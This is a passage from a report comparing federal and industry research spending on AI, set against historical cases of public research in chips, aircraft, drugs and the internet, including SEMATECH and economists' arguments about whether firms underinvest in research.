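# What public research can do when industry spends far more: evidence from medicines, chips, aircraft and the internet, and its bearing on frontier AI

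## Public and private research spending, and the gap in AI

Public research is research that a government pays for, whether a university, a government laboratory or a company does the work. During the twentieth century, the United States government used it to shape several industries that now spend heavily on their own research, including pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, aerospace and the internet. Federal agencies paid for science, supported technical standards, ran shared equipment such as wind tunnels, tested products and trained researchers. In artificial intelligence, companies spend many times more than government does, which raises the question of whether those methods still work, especially for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them.

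Industry spends far more on AI research than government does, but the ratio is hard to establish. The usual comparisons set a government research budget against private sums that also paid for many other things, and the ratio can be 13 to 1 or 100 to 1 depending on what is counted on each side.

### Types of research, and who pays for them

Statisticians divide research and development (R&D) into three types. In *Public and Private R&D Are Complements—Not Substitutes*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes basic research as a search for new knowledge, not necessarily with a particular application in mind. Applied research uses such knowledge to address a practical problem, and experimental development turns the results into new or better products.

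Drug making includes examples of each. Research into the venom of the Gila monster, a desert lizard, helped lead to GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, which treat diabetes and obesity. A biologist who studies what the venom contains is doing basic research. A chemist who tests whether a compound like one in the venom can control blood sugar is doing applied research. A company that settles the dose, runs trials in patients and learns to make the drug in quantity is doing development.

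US businesses performed $722 billion of R&D in 2023 but paid for only $635 billion of it themselves, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Federal agencies and other outside funders paid for the rest. (NCSES is the statistics office of the National Science Foundation, or NSF, the main federal funder of general science.) The federal government pays for much more research than its own staff carry out. In 2023, 43 per cent of federal R&D money went to the government's own and contractor-run laboratories, 31 per cent to universities and 19 per cent to companies, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Companies received 64 per cent in 1959.

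The table gives the latest national figures, including estimates for 2024. The totals come from NCSES, and most of the shares come from the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The business share of applied research is the corrected figure that NCSES (2026) issued in June, and the federal share of development follows by subtraction.

| Type of research | US total, 2024 | Federal government paid for | Businesses carried out |
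|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $145 billion | 40% | 32% |
| Applied research | $180 billion | 26% | 65% |
| Experimental development | $668 billion | about 12% | 91% |
| All R&D | $993 billion | 19% | 77% |

The government's share of basic research is thus about twice its share of total R&D. Businesses still paid for 34 per cent of basic research in 2024, or roughly $49 billion against the federal government's $58 billion, and their share has been growing. Most federal R&D money does not go to basic science. The National Science Board reports that 49 per cent of federal R&D obligations in fiscal 2024 went to development, and that the defence department accounted for half of all R&D obligations.

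The overall balance has also reversed. The economist Matt Clancy calculates in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* that in 1964, at the height of the space race, the federal government spent more than two dollars on R&D for every private dollar. By 2022, it spent 24 cents.

### The usual comparison in AI, brought up to date

CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* makes a typical comparison between roughly $3.3 billion of federal funding for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 and more than $109 billion of US private AI investment in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

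The federal figure of $3,316 million needs correcting because it was the administration's request for fiscal 2025, according to tables from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. The final figure for fiscal 2023 was $3,122 million and the enacted figure for 2024 was $2,978 million, before small supplements in both years. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $2.8 billion, according to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Five years earlier, a national commission on AI and security had urged $32 billion for fiscal 2026.

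The $2.8 billion probably understates what agencies have had to spend, because it comes from a budget request with deep cuts that Congress did not make. The request would have cut NSF's funding for all computing research from $1,962 million to $836 million. Tech Policy Press reports that NSF as a whole received about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026, the same as the year before.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, uses a different method and gives a higher figure for public spending. It counts AI-related grants and contracts in federal award records, including defence, and puts the total for 2024 at about $5.9 billion, of which $5.05 billion was grants. The health department awarded the largest share of the grant money, about 42 per cent, so a good part of that money presumably pays for medical research that uses AI and has little to do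 with building better models.

More federal money may be coming. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 agencies to a programme that applies AI to science. These pledges of awards, datasets and facilities can't substitute for a yearly research budget. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the fiscal 2027 budget proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers but cut non-defence R&D by 10 per cent.

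Private investment has grown much faster. Stanford HAI puts US private AI investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure that CSIS used. The 2025 figure is about 100 times the $2.8 billion request and about 49 times the $5.9 billion in awards.

Individual companies now spend far more on AI than any public AI programme. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

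### Why these comparisons mislead

The investment figure includes money that companies spend on things other than research, including the large costs of serving customers, sales and administration, and they may not spend it in the year they raise it. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate that the company's expenses in 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. The investment figure also leaves out research that companies fund from their own revenue, such as the AI research Google pays for with advertising revenue.

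Including data-centre construction inflates the gap further. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Official statistics separate such spending from research. Under the definitions in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024), a company reports the yearly depreciation of long-lived research equipment as R&D, not its purchase price. If a firm buys $5 billion of chips, writes them off evenly over five years and uses half of them for research, its reported R&D rises by $500 million a year, a tenth of the purchase price.

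Defence is the most common omission from figures for public spending. NITRD's estimate for fiscal 2025 includes $2,357 million of "core" AI research. About $754 million of that, nearly a third, belongs to the Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense) and its research agency DARPA. The $3.3 billion figure excludes both.

The $2,357 million and $3.3 billion figures cover different sets of projects, so the gap between them does not show a fall in spending. Core AI covers only work whose main subject is AI. The larger non-defence figure also includes AI projects that agencies file under robotics, data management, cybersecurity and other headings, which made up $1,208 million of the $3,122 million total in fiscal 2023. Whether a project on robot perception belongs in the AI budget is a matter of judgement, and agencies and companies may judge it differently.

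International comparisons are even less reliable. Stanford HAI reports $454 million of public AI contracts in the United Kingdom in 2024 and $207 million in Germany. But its European data exclude grants, which make up 86 per cent of the American total, and often record a contract's maximum value instead of what the government paid.

### What research compute buys

Even when AI companies' research spending is separated from their other spending, it is easy to misjudge what it pays for. Public discussion tends to focus on the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of research compute spending goes to these runs.

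They had spending data for three developers. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their research compute when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI had already estimated OpenAI's for 2024. For the two Chinese firms Denain and Wu then priced the final runs themselves, starting from the number of arithmetic operations each model took to train:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

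Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed that it was mostly between 15 and 35 per cent for the main phase of training, and that chips rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For example, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and at 25 per cent utilisation, would need about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

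| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remainder went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before committing to them, and models that the companies never released. The sample is only three companies, and the estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train; without that family of models, the share drops to about 12 per cent. The percentages are also shares of spending rather than of computing operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

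Even so, the pattern held for a company spending billions and for two spending a few hundred million or less. Most of a developer's research compute goes to finding out what works. The price of one training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of learning how to do it, and a rival that learns from publications, or from the leader's own models, might avoid much of that cost. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as would be expected of a follower, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's.

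This spending, which excludes data centres, can properly be compared with a public research budget. In 2024 one company spent about $5 billion on research compute, more than the $2,978 million enacted that year for all federal non-defence AI research.

### The closest like-for-like ratio

The best industry-wide figure to compare with a federal research budget comes from a survey that asks companies what they spent on research. Drawing on the official business survey, the National Science Board reports that US businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023. The information industry accounted for 60 per cent of this and manufacturers for 26 per cent. Federal non-defence AI research came to $3.122 billion in fiscal 2023, so the business total was about 21 times as large.

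The ratio depends considerably on which public spending is counted. Stanford HAI's yearly series implies about $4.9 billion of federal AI awards in 2023, including defence, which lowers the ratio to 13 to 1, though some of those awards paid for services rather than research. Counting only core non-defence AI raises it to 34 to 1, but that is probably too strict, since nothing suggests that companies defined AI so narrowly in their own returns. The $65 billion may include some public money, because it counts the research that firms performed, whoever paid for it. Across all fields, federal agencies pay for about 5 per cent of business R&D.

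The date of the business figure matters more than any of this. Companies funded $29 billion of AI R&D in 2021, according to NCSES, and that amount more than doubled in two years. At the same pace it would have reached about $145 billion in 2025, and with federal non-defence spending still near $3 billion, the ratio would be close to 50 to 1. This is an extrapolation, and a better number may be slow to arrive because the survey that asked companies about R&D ended after its 2024 round and its questions are moving to another survey, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* page.

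A fair estimate is that businesses spent about 20 times as much as the federal government on AI research of every kind in 2023. Both totals include more than frontier AI. The federal total covers work in medicine, agriculture, robotics and many other fields, and the business total includes spending by manufacturers to add AI to their products. The gap for frontier AI in 2026 is almost certainly wider, but no published statistics show by how much.

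## Whether industry already outspent government in the four historical cases

Businesses spend about 20 times as much as the federal government on AI research. The gap was not that wide in any of the four historical industries when public research did its best-known work. Federal agencies paid for most aerospace research, all of the ARPANET and almost half of the research behind early chips. Industry has clearly outspent government only in pharmaceuticals, where the ratio is closer to 2 to 1.

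### Who paid for the research

Federal contracts funded more than four-fifths of the R&D that aircraft and missile companies performed around 1960, according to the National Science Foundation's industry surveys. Much of that money went into missiles and warplanes, so the public share of research on civil aircraft was probably lower.

In chips, government and industry spent roughly equal amounts. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation* (2020), a report from the American chip makers' trade group, cites an estimate that the federal government funded almost 50 per cent of semiconductor R&D between 1950 and 1970. The public share of transistor research was smaller at Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory that invented the transistor. American Compass' *The indispensable and effective role of public policy*, an essay from an advocacy group that favours industrial policy, puts it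 at roughly 25 per cent.

The internet grew from the ARPANET, a computer network that DARPA, then called ARPA, funded from the start. The agency hired a private firm to build the machines that passed messages between sites from 1969. Government led the spending on packet switching, the ARPANET's method of breaking messages into small blocks. AT&T showed little interest in the method, though it had a far larger budget for communications research overall.

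Drug research is the clearest case of industry outspending government. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, estimated that drug companies spent $83 billion on R&D in 2019. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had a budget of about $39 billion that year, much of which had no direct link to drugs. The companies' lead is fairly recent. CBO estimated that their spending had grown about tenfold since the 1980s after inflation. In 2019 prices, that implies they spent roughly $8 billion a year in the 1980s, less than the NIH's mid-1980s budget of more than $10 billion.

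| Industry and date | Private research spending per public dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles, about 1960 | less than $0.25 | National Science Foundation |
| Semiconductors, 1950–1970 | about $1 | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| ARPANET, from 1969 | none within the project | ARPA paid the whole cost |
| Pharmaceuticals, 2019 | about $2 | CBO; NIH budget |
| Semiconductors, 2019 | $23, or $7 with related fields | Semiconductor Industry Association |
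| AI, 2023 | about $21 | National Science Board; NITRD |

Of the four industries, only chips in 2019 had a gap between industry and public research spending like AI's, and only if public research is limited to work on semiconductors specifically. Chip companies spent nearly $40 billion, while federal agencies spent $1.7 billion on semiconductor research, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Including the $4.3 billion that agencies spent on related fields lowers the ratio to about 7 to 1.

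It is hard to say when industry began to outspend government. The Semiconductor Industry Association claims that around 1978 federal spending was more than double private spending, at $1 billion against $0.4 billion. A few pages later, it says the two were about equal in 1978, each at about 0.02 per cent of GDP. The federal figures for those years are extrapolations from later budgets, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

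Public research still had some successes after industry began to outspend government. The association's appendix on *Sparking Innovation* describes a 1996 DARPA contract that supported university work on the FinFET, a new transistor design that chip makers brought to market in 2011. The appendix adds that innovation in the industry would have stalled without this work, but offers no evidence about what companies would have done instead. The integrated circuit dates from the earlier period, when government and industry spent roughly equal amounts and government was also the industry's main customer.

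### Government as the first buyer of chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and the connections between them on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made one by hand in 1958, and the following year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture them. Neither invention came out of a government research contract. But the chips cost too much for commercial buyers, and for the first few years nearly all of them went to the armed forces and NASA. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reproduces the sales figures from a study by the economist Richard Nelson.

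| Year | US chip shipments | Shipments to federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

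Over the seven years, the government bought $402 million of the $828 million in chips sold, or just under half. Its purchases grew every year, but its share fell because other customers, who had bought almost nothing in 1963, were buying $197 million a year by 1968.

Two programmes accounted for much of the early demand for chips. The Apollo guidance computer, which steered astronauts to the Moon, used Fairchild chips, and the Computer History Museum says the project needed 200,000 chips in total. The Air Force chose chips for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile, and in autumn 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to develop and make 13 custom circuits for it. By 1965, according to the museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips.

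Popular accounts tend to give Apollo more of the credit. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a television documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60 per cent of American chips by the mid-1960s. It also reports that Fairchild shipped about 100,000 chips for Apollo in 1964. Even at $29.10 each, a price the programme had paid two years earlier, those would have cost $2.9 million, or 7 per cent of that year's chip sales. NASA also bought chips for other purposes and from other firms, but 60 per cent still looks much too high as a share of the market by value.

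Prices fell steeply while the government was buying. EEJournal reports that the MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer ordered its first 100 Fairchild chips in February 1962 at $43.50 each and paid $29.10 each for 200 more in April. According to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry*, a 1965 trade article, many early components had cost more than $100, and some circuits for industrial use by then cost a dollar.

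Large orders probably caused part of this fall in price, because chip makers waste less material and find cheaper methods as they produce more. The first Apollo orders can't have contributed, because they were tiny and Fairchild filled them from stock within days. The price cut between February and April 1962 must have had other causes, such as Fairchild's wish to win the customer. The argument that government purchases lowered prices therefore rests on the much larger volumes of 1963 to 1965, when buyers who cared more about weight and reliability than price kept production lines busy until chips were cheap enough for everyone else.

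The record suggests that these government purchases did more for chips than public research did. Private firms made the decisive inventions, and for three years the government bought almost all the chips produced. Public research money also mattered. Electronics World describes government subsidies to Texas Instruments for developing chips for space and military use. But a development contract for a missile circuit and an order for thousands of finished circuits served the same programme, and the contract probably would not have achieved much without the order.

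Government purchases also make the spending ratios harder to interpret. A company that sells to the government at a profit can spend some of that profit on research, which statisticians then count as private. The near-even split between public and private funding of chip research from 1950 to 1970 therefore understates how much the industry's research depended on public money.

Minuteman and Apollo most likely brought the mass production of chips forward by several years. The evidence does not show that chips would have failed without the government. Commercial firms differed greatly in how soon they wanted integrated circuits. Scientific Data Systems shipped a computer with them in 1964, when the government was still taking 85 per cent of output, while IBM waited until 1969. Without government demand, some firms would probably still have bought them eventually at higher prices.

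### The military debt of the first jet airliners

Boeing's 707, which entered service in 1958, was the first American jet airliner. Its engine was a civil version of the B-52 bomber's, and its layout, with swept wings and engines hung beneath them in pods, followed Boeing's earlier bombers. Boeing spent about $16 million of its own money on the prototype, but it had earned most of its income from military aircraft. The Air Force then ordered tankers based on the same prototype and eventually bought more than 700. Boeing could spread much of its design and factory cost over the tanker and the airliner.

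The rival Douglas DC-8 had no military order for its airframe, yet it entered service less than a year after the 707. By this rough comparison, an assured government customer was evidently not essential for building a jet airliner, though it made the venture much less risky for Boeing. Both aircraft used the same military-derived engine, so it is easier to show that they depended on military engine development than that the tanker order was necessary. Engine development is a form of public research, even if its purpose was to equip a bomber. Government wind tunnels, which served many manufacturers at once, also contributed.

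### SEMATECH, a subsidy to a mostly private industry

By the late 1980s chips had become a largely private business. Military uses accounted for 15 per cent of the integrated circuits consumed in the United States in 1986, according to *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Federal agencies were spending $400 million to $500 million a year on semiconductor research, much of it on circuits that could survive nuclear war or on materials with distant commercial uses. A sample of American semiconductor firms, which omits giants such as IBM, spent $3.2 billion on R&D in 1991. These firms thus spent at least six times as much as the government, allowing for the difference in dates.

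SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed with the government in 1987, is a better test of public money in these conditions than Apollo or Minuteman. Its members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Each paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and the Department of Defense matched the total, up to $100 million.

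Japanese competition had prompted the creation of SEMATECH. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, recalled at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that American factories got 80 to 90 per cent of their silicon wafers through the production line successfully, against 98 per cent in Japan. He added that Japanese plants turned out two to three times as many wafers with the same equipment. SEMATECH was meant to close this manufacturing gap. It did not design chips, and its rules barred it from selling them. It excluded foreign-owned firms and turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary.

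Webre explained why companies might neglect such work. A firm could protect a new chip design for a while, but rivals could copy a better production method fairly easily, often by buying the same machines. The machine makers were mostly too small to pay for much research. Chip companies spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on manufacturing technology and the equipment makers about $500 million, so SEMATECH's planned budget of $250 million would raise the total by about a third. Although the federal $100 million was small compared with the industry's total research budget, it was large for manufacturing technology, where SEMATECH would spend it.

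SEMATECH first set up production lines based on memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T, but its members disagreed about what they wanted from it. Some expected the next generation of chip technology, while others expected joint work on manufacturing. It then turned to the equipment makers, and its spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half the budget. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had become a source of grants for equipment companies. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 per cent of SEMATECH's research money supported projects meant to give usable results within one to three years.

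American chip makers regained market share in the following years, and Moore thought SEMATECH had played a part. But the recovery alone is weak evidence of the consortium's effect, because the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competitors, and demand had shifted from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors, where American firms led.

#### What happened to members' own research

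Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked the narrower question of whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. Under their "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH bound members to pay together for research that firms normally avoid because it also helps their rivals, so members' total research spending should rise, by at most 1 per cent of sales. Under their "sharing" hypothesis, SEMATECH did once what each firm would otherwise have done separately, so members' spending should fall.

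Their model of sharing treats a firm's useful research as the sum of two parts:

useful research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' contributions

Here λ is the government's matching rate, which is 1 when it adds a dollar for every dollar from members. θ is the value to one firm of a dollar of SEMATECH research, compared with a dollar spent in its own laboratory. Suppose 14 firms of equal size each contribute 1 per cent of sales and the government matches their contributions. The consortium's budget then equals 28 per cent of one firm's sales. If θ is 0.1, each member can cut its own research by 2.8 per cent of sales and be no worse off. After paying its 1 per cent fee, it saves 1.8 per cent of sales.

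Irwin and Klenow tested this with the published accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 SEMATECH members. They compared the ratio of research to sales at members and non-members, before and after 1988. They controlled for each firm's usual level of research, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide swings.

Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of about 1.4 per cent of sales. In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. By this estimate, they would have spent about $300 million more without SEMATECH, or about $2.5 billion. In the simplified model, a fall of that size corresponds to a θ of about 0.09, meaning that each dollar spent at the consortium would have replaced nine cents of research at each of 14 firms, or about $1.20 altogether.

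Under the sharing hypothesis, the fall in private research was a gain, because the members learned as much as before and paid less for it. It looks like crowding out only because public money went in as private research went down. The finding still counts against the subsidy, because if sharing saves companies money, they have every incentive to arrange it themselves. Irwin and Klenow concluded that only the commitment hypothesis offers a rationale for public funding.

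Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that the firms that joined SEMATECH were not a random selection and that their comparison could not detect an effect on non-members. Their results for productivity and investment were too imprecise to be informative. They also surveyed all 14 members. Of the five that replied, three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending and two said it had let them spend less.

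#### The re-analysis

Flamm and Wang (2003) went back to the original data in *SEMATECH Revisited*, a National Academies paper, and found serious errors in the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate of the fall, printed as about one percentage point, should have been a hundredth of a point. The corresponding estimate that gave larger firms more weight was still about 1.5 points. The effect therefore depended on how much weight the largest companies were given.

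The sample was also a poor match for the question. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design semiconductors, and many others made only simple components. All six SEMATECH members came from a small group of large, diversified chip makers. When Flamm and Wang compared members only with similar firms, the fall was no longer statistically significant. They then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the margins of error grew.

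They judged that SEMATECH had perhaps reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this effect could not settle whether SEMATECH deserved a subsidy. They objected partly on theoretical grounds, because Irwin and Klenow had assumed that SEMATECH's research and a firm's own research were substitutes, when the two might also depend on each other. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting a product of their own, and at full cost neither product is worth pursuing. Splitting the preliminary work may make both products profitable and lead both firms to do more research, even though neither learns from the other's private work.

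Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that members kept funding the consortium after the subsidy ended in 1996, and at higher levels than before. This is good evidence that SEMATECH was worth its price to them, but weaker evidence for the federal contribution, since an organisation that members will fund on their own may not need public money. The subsidy may still have been necessary to start the consortium. Clark McFadden, who chaired the symposium session at which Moore spoke, thought it probably would not have formed without the government, whose involvement made most firms feel they had to join.

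SEMATECH suggests that public money can reorganise research in an industry that already spends much more than the government, particularly where companies share a problem and none can profit much from solving it alone. It is still unknown whether the results justified about $850 million of federal spending.

### The claim of $16.50 for every federal dollar

The Semiconductor Industry Association claims far more confidently that each federal dollar invested in semiconductor research has added $16.50 to US GDP, and that federal research stimulates private research. Consultants at Nathan Associates produced the estimate by combining two statistical relationships. A 10 per cent rise in federal research is associated with a 4.2 per cent rise in private semiconductor research five years later, and a 10 per cent rise in private research is associated with a 5 per cent rise in the output of the computer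 and electronics industry.

Each relationship rests on only 17 yearly observations, and the first involves estimating the effects of five factors at once. Federal research, private research and electronics output can all grow over such a period for separate reasons, and in this kind of calculation their shared trend could look like cause and effect. The calculation also has no comparison group, whereas Irwin and Klenow's study, despite its faults, compared firms that joined SEMATECH with firms that did not.

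The federal data are weaker still. The consultants had budget figures only from 2003 onwards and extrapolated the earlier years. Judging by the dates of their other data, about seven of the 17 observations in the first relationship use extrapolated values. Their total for federal research also includes national supercomputing centres and the National Science Foundation's general budgets for physics, chemistry and mathematics.

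The association's forecast doesn't match its headline either. It predicts that an extra $15.6 billion of federal research would add $161 billion to GDP by 2029, or about $10 per dollar. Some benefits might arrive after 2029, but the gap shows how much the estimated return depends on the period chosen. The association published these figures to support a request for more federal funding. They are much weaker evidence than the two SEMATECH studies, which could not establish a return.

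### Government as a customer for AI

If early chips owed more to government orders than to government research, the size of the public AI research budget may matter less than what agencies buy. The contrast with the 1960s is even sharper for purchases. Most of the federal AI awards that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 were grants, and contracts with all suppliers totaled about $0.85 billion. Some of those contracts paid for research, and the count may omit classified purchases and AI bought as part of other software.

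Leading AI companies now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, nearly all of it from businesses and consumers. Government purchases made up 37 per cent of the chip market in 1968. To reach the same share of a $50 billion AI market, the government would have to buy $18.5 billion of AI a year, more than 20 times the 2024 contracts. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Their combined maximum of $800 million is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

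The terms of sale have also changed. In 1962 the government paid $43.50 for a chip that hardly anyone else would buy. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year's use of its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency, and Anthropic made a similar offer within days.

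## Why a small public budget can change a large industry

A government can change an industry without outspending it or buying most of its output, by paying for something that firms need but will not fund themselves. This argument has four premises: firms spend too little on knowledge that they cannot keep to themselves, public money pays for such knowledge, the knowledge reaches firms, and firms would not have produced it without public money. Critics have disputed all four. The argument may also hold for one industry but not another, because a premise could be true of drugs, for example, but false of chips.

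### Knowledge that firms cannot keep

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, economists at the American research institute RAND, developed the first premise in papers published in 1959 and 1962. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons why a market economy would spend too little on research.

Research is risky, and firms can't properly insure against failure, because a payout for failure would give them less reason to make the project succeed. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they know it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers through elaborate tests that a metal withstands great heat. The inventor might use a patent to collect fees from people who use the metal, but a researcher who reads the result and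 goes on to test related metals also benefits, and no workable law could make everyone further down that chain pay. Information also costs very little to share, so any fee that rewards the inventor also discourages some people from using the invention.

Even an inventor with a perfect patent would collect less than the invention could be worth to society, and the shortfall is larger for more important inventions. Suppose competing firms make a product for $60 a unit, and buyers want 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, so that 40 units sell. In Arrow's model, an inventor who lowers the cost to $50 charges the firms a royalty of $10 a unit and collects $400. Free use of the invention would have been worth $450 to society. An inventor who lowers the cost to $10 earns the most by charging $45 a unit, which brings in $2,025, but free use would have been worth $3,250. The inventor's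 share of the possible benefit falls from 89 to 62 per cent.

Arrow expected the underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, since its results are useful mainly for further research. Nelson had made a similar argument, but he had assumed that nobody could patent a basic finding. Nelson (2006) admitted in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* that this was wrong. American courts had long accepted patents on purified natural substances such as adrenaline. A firm with such a patent can keep more of the gain from its research, which weakens the claim that firms underinvest. But it can also shut out competing researchers, and Nelson thought this would slow progress, because a field advances fastest when many people with different ideas can work from the same science.

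### Kealey's case against public science

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, denies that economic growth requires public research. His essay *The Case against Public Science* (2013) set off a debate in Cato Unbound, the online journal of a libertarian think tank, and he later developed the argument with the economist Martin Ricketts. In *Innovative Economic Growth*, Kealey and Ricketts (2020) argued that Britain during the Industrial Revolution and the United States before the Second World War left civil research to the market, and that each became the world's leading economy. They added that France and the German states funded research systematically but were still poorer per head in 1914 and 1939.

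Kealey and Ricketts argue that researchers cannot simply copy one another. Much scientific knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work rather than reading about it, so only a firm that does research can use other firms' research. They call research a "contribution good", which firms produce partly to gain access to what others know. If ten researchers each share one idea, each can choose among 120 combinations of three ideas and 252 of five. Kealey and Ricketts cite a survey of 11 American steel companies, ten of which regularly exchanged proprietary information with others.

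The history is less clear than they suggest. The political scientist David Guston, replying in Cato Unbound (2013), pointed out that the federal government and the states had supported American science well before the war, especially in geology and higher education. Edison, Bell and the Wright brothers worked after this support began and depended on government patents. Countries also differed in much besides research policy, so we can learn little about the effects of public science from their incomes in 1914.

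The contribution good is a better argument because it explains why firms publish, attend conferences and swap results with rivals, which is puzzling on Arrow's account. But the steel companies were sharing what they had learned from making steel, which they would have made anyway. Their example does not show that anyone would pay for research with no product in view. Nelson made a related point in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of one of Kealey's books. He wrote that large electronics companies had funded basic research when few competitors could exploit the results, and cut it back when global competition grew. But he accepted Kealey's point that government programmes to develop particular technologies for civilian markets had mostly failed.

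Kealey also conceded, in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Public Goods and Crowding Out* (2013), that society could not leave research solely to profit-making firms, and he looked to foundations and charities for most of the rest. Kealey and Ricketts accept that markets will neglect some subjects, such as rare diseases, and that their model does not prove that markets produce the best rate of growth. Theory can't settle the remaining dispute over how much research would go undone if it were left to firms and charities.

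### What public money pays for

About half of federal R&D money goes to development, so governments do not fund only the knowledge that firms neglect. Even so, publicly funded inventions differ from private ones on average. Dyèvre (2025), in *Public vs. private R&D*, found that American patents with public funding cite scientific papers nearly four times as often as other patents. They are also 19 per cent more likely to open up a new class of technology, after adjusting for the money spent and the inventors' productivity. Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, found a similar pattern in more than 7 million patents. About 3 per cent of all the patents had public funding, compared with 14 per cent of the most disruptive 0.1 per cent.

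The economist Mariana Mazzucato went much further in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), arguing that governments do more than fill gaps that markets leave. In her account, they took the early risks behind the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and other technologies in the iPhone before private investors arrived. Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for an ingredient is not the same as creating the product. Many of Mazzucato's examples came from military programmes whose managers had no consumer product in mind, and a list of successes leaves out what the same people and money might have achieved elsewhere. Kealey similarly criticised Mazzucato over the claim that ARPA had delivered the modern world.

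McCloskey and Mingardi are right that a list of successes cannot show what would have happened without the government, and a list of failures is just as easy to compile. Gazzani and colleagues give examples of both. Public money supported the research behind PageRank, Google's original search algorithm, and the discovery of RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. It also paid for 15 years of work on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never became viable, and supported Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt.

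The objection about military purposes is weaker. It counts against the idea that officials can foresee which products will succeed. But public research can help an industry without that foresight, because a radio engineer can use a result whether the agency that funded it wanted a missile or a telephone.

### How the knowledge reaches firms

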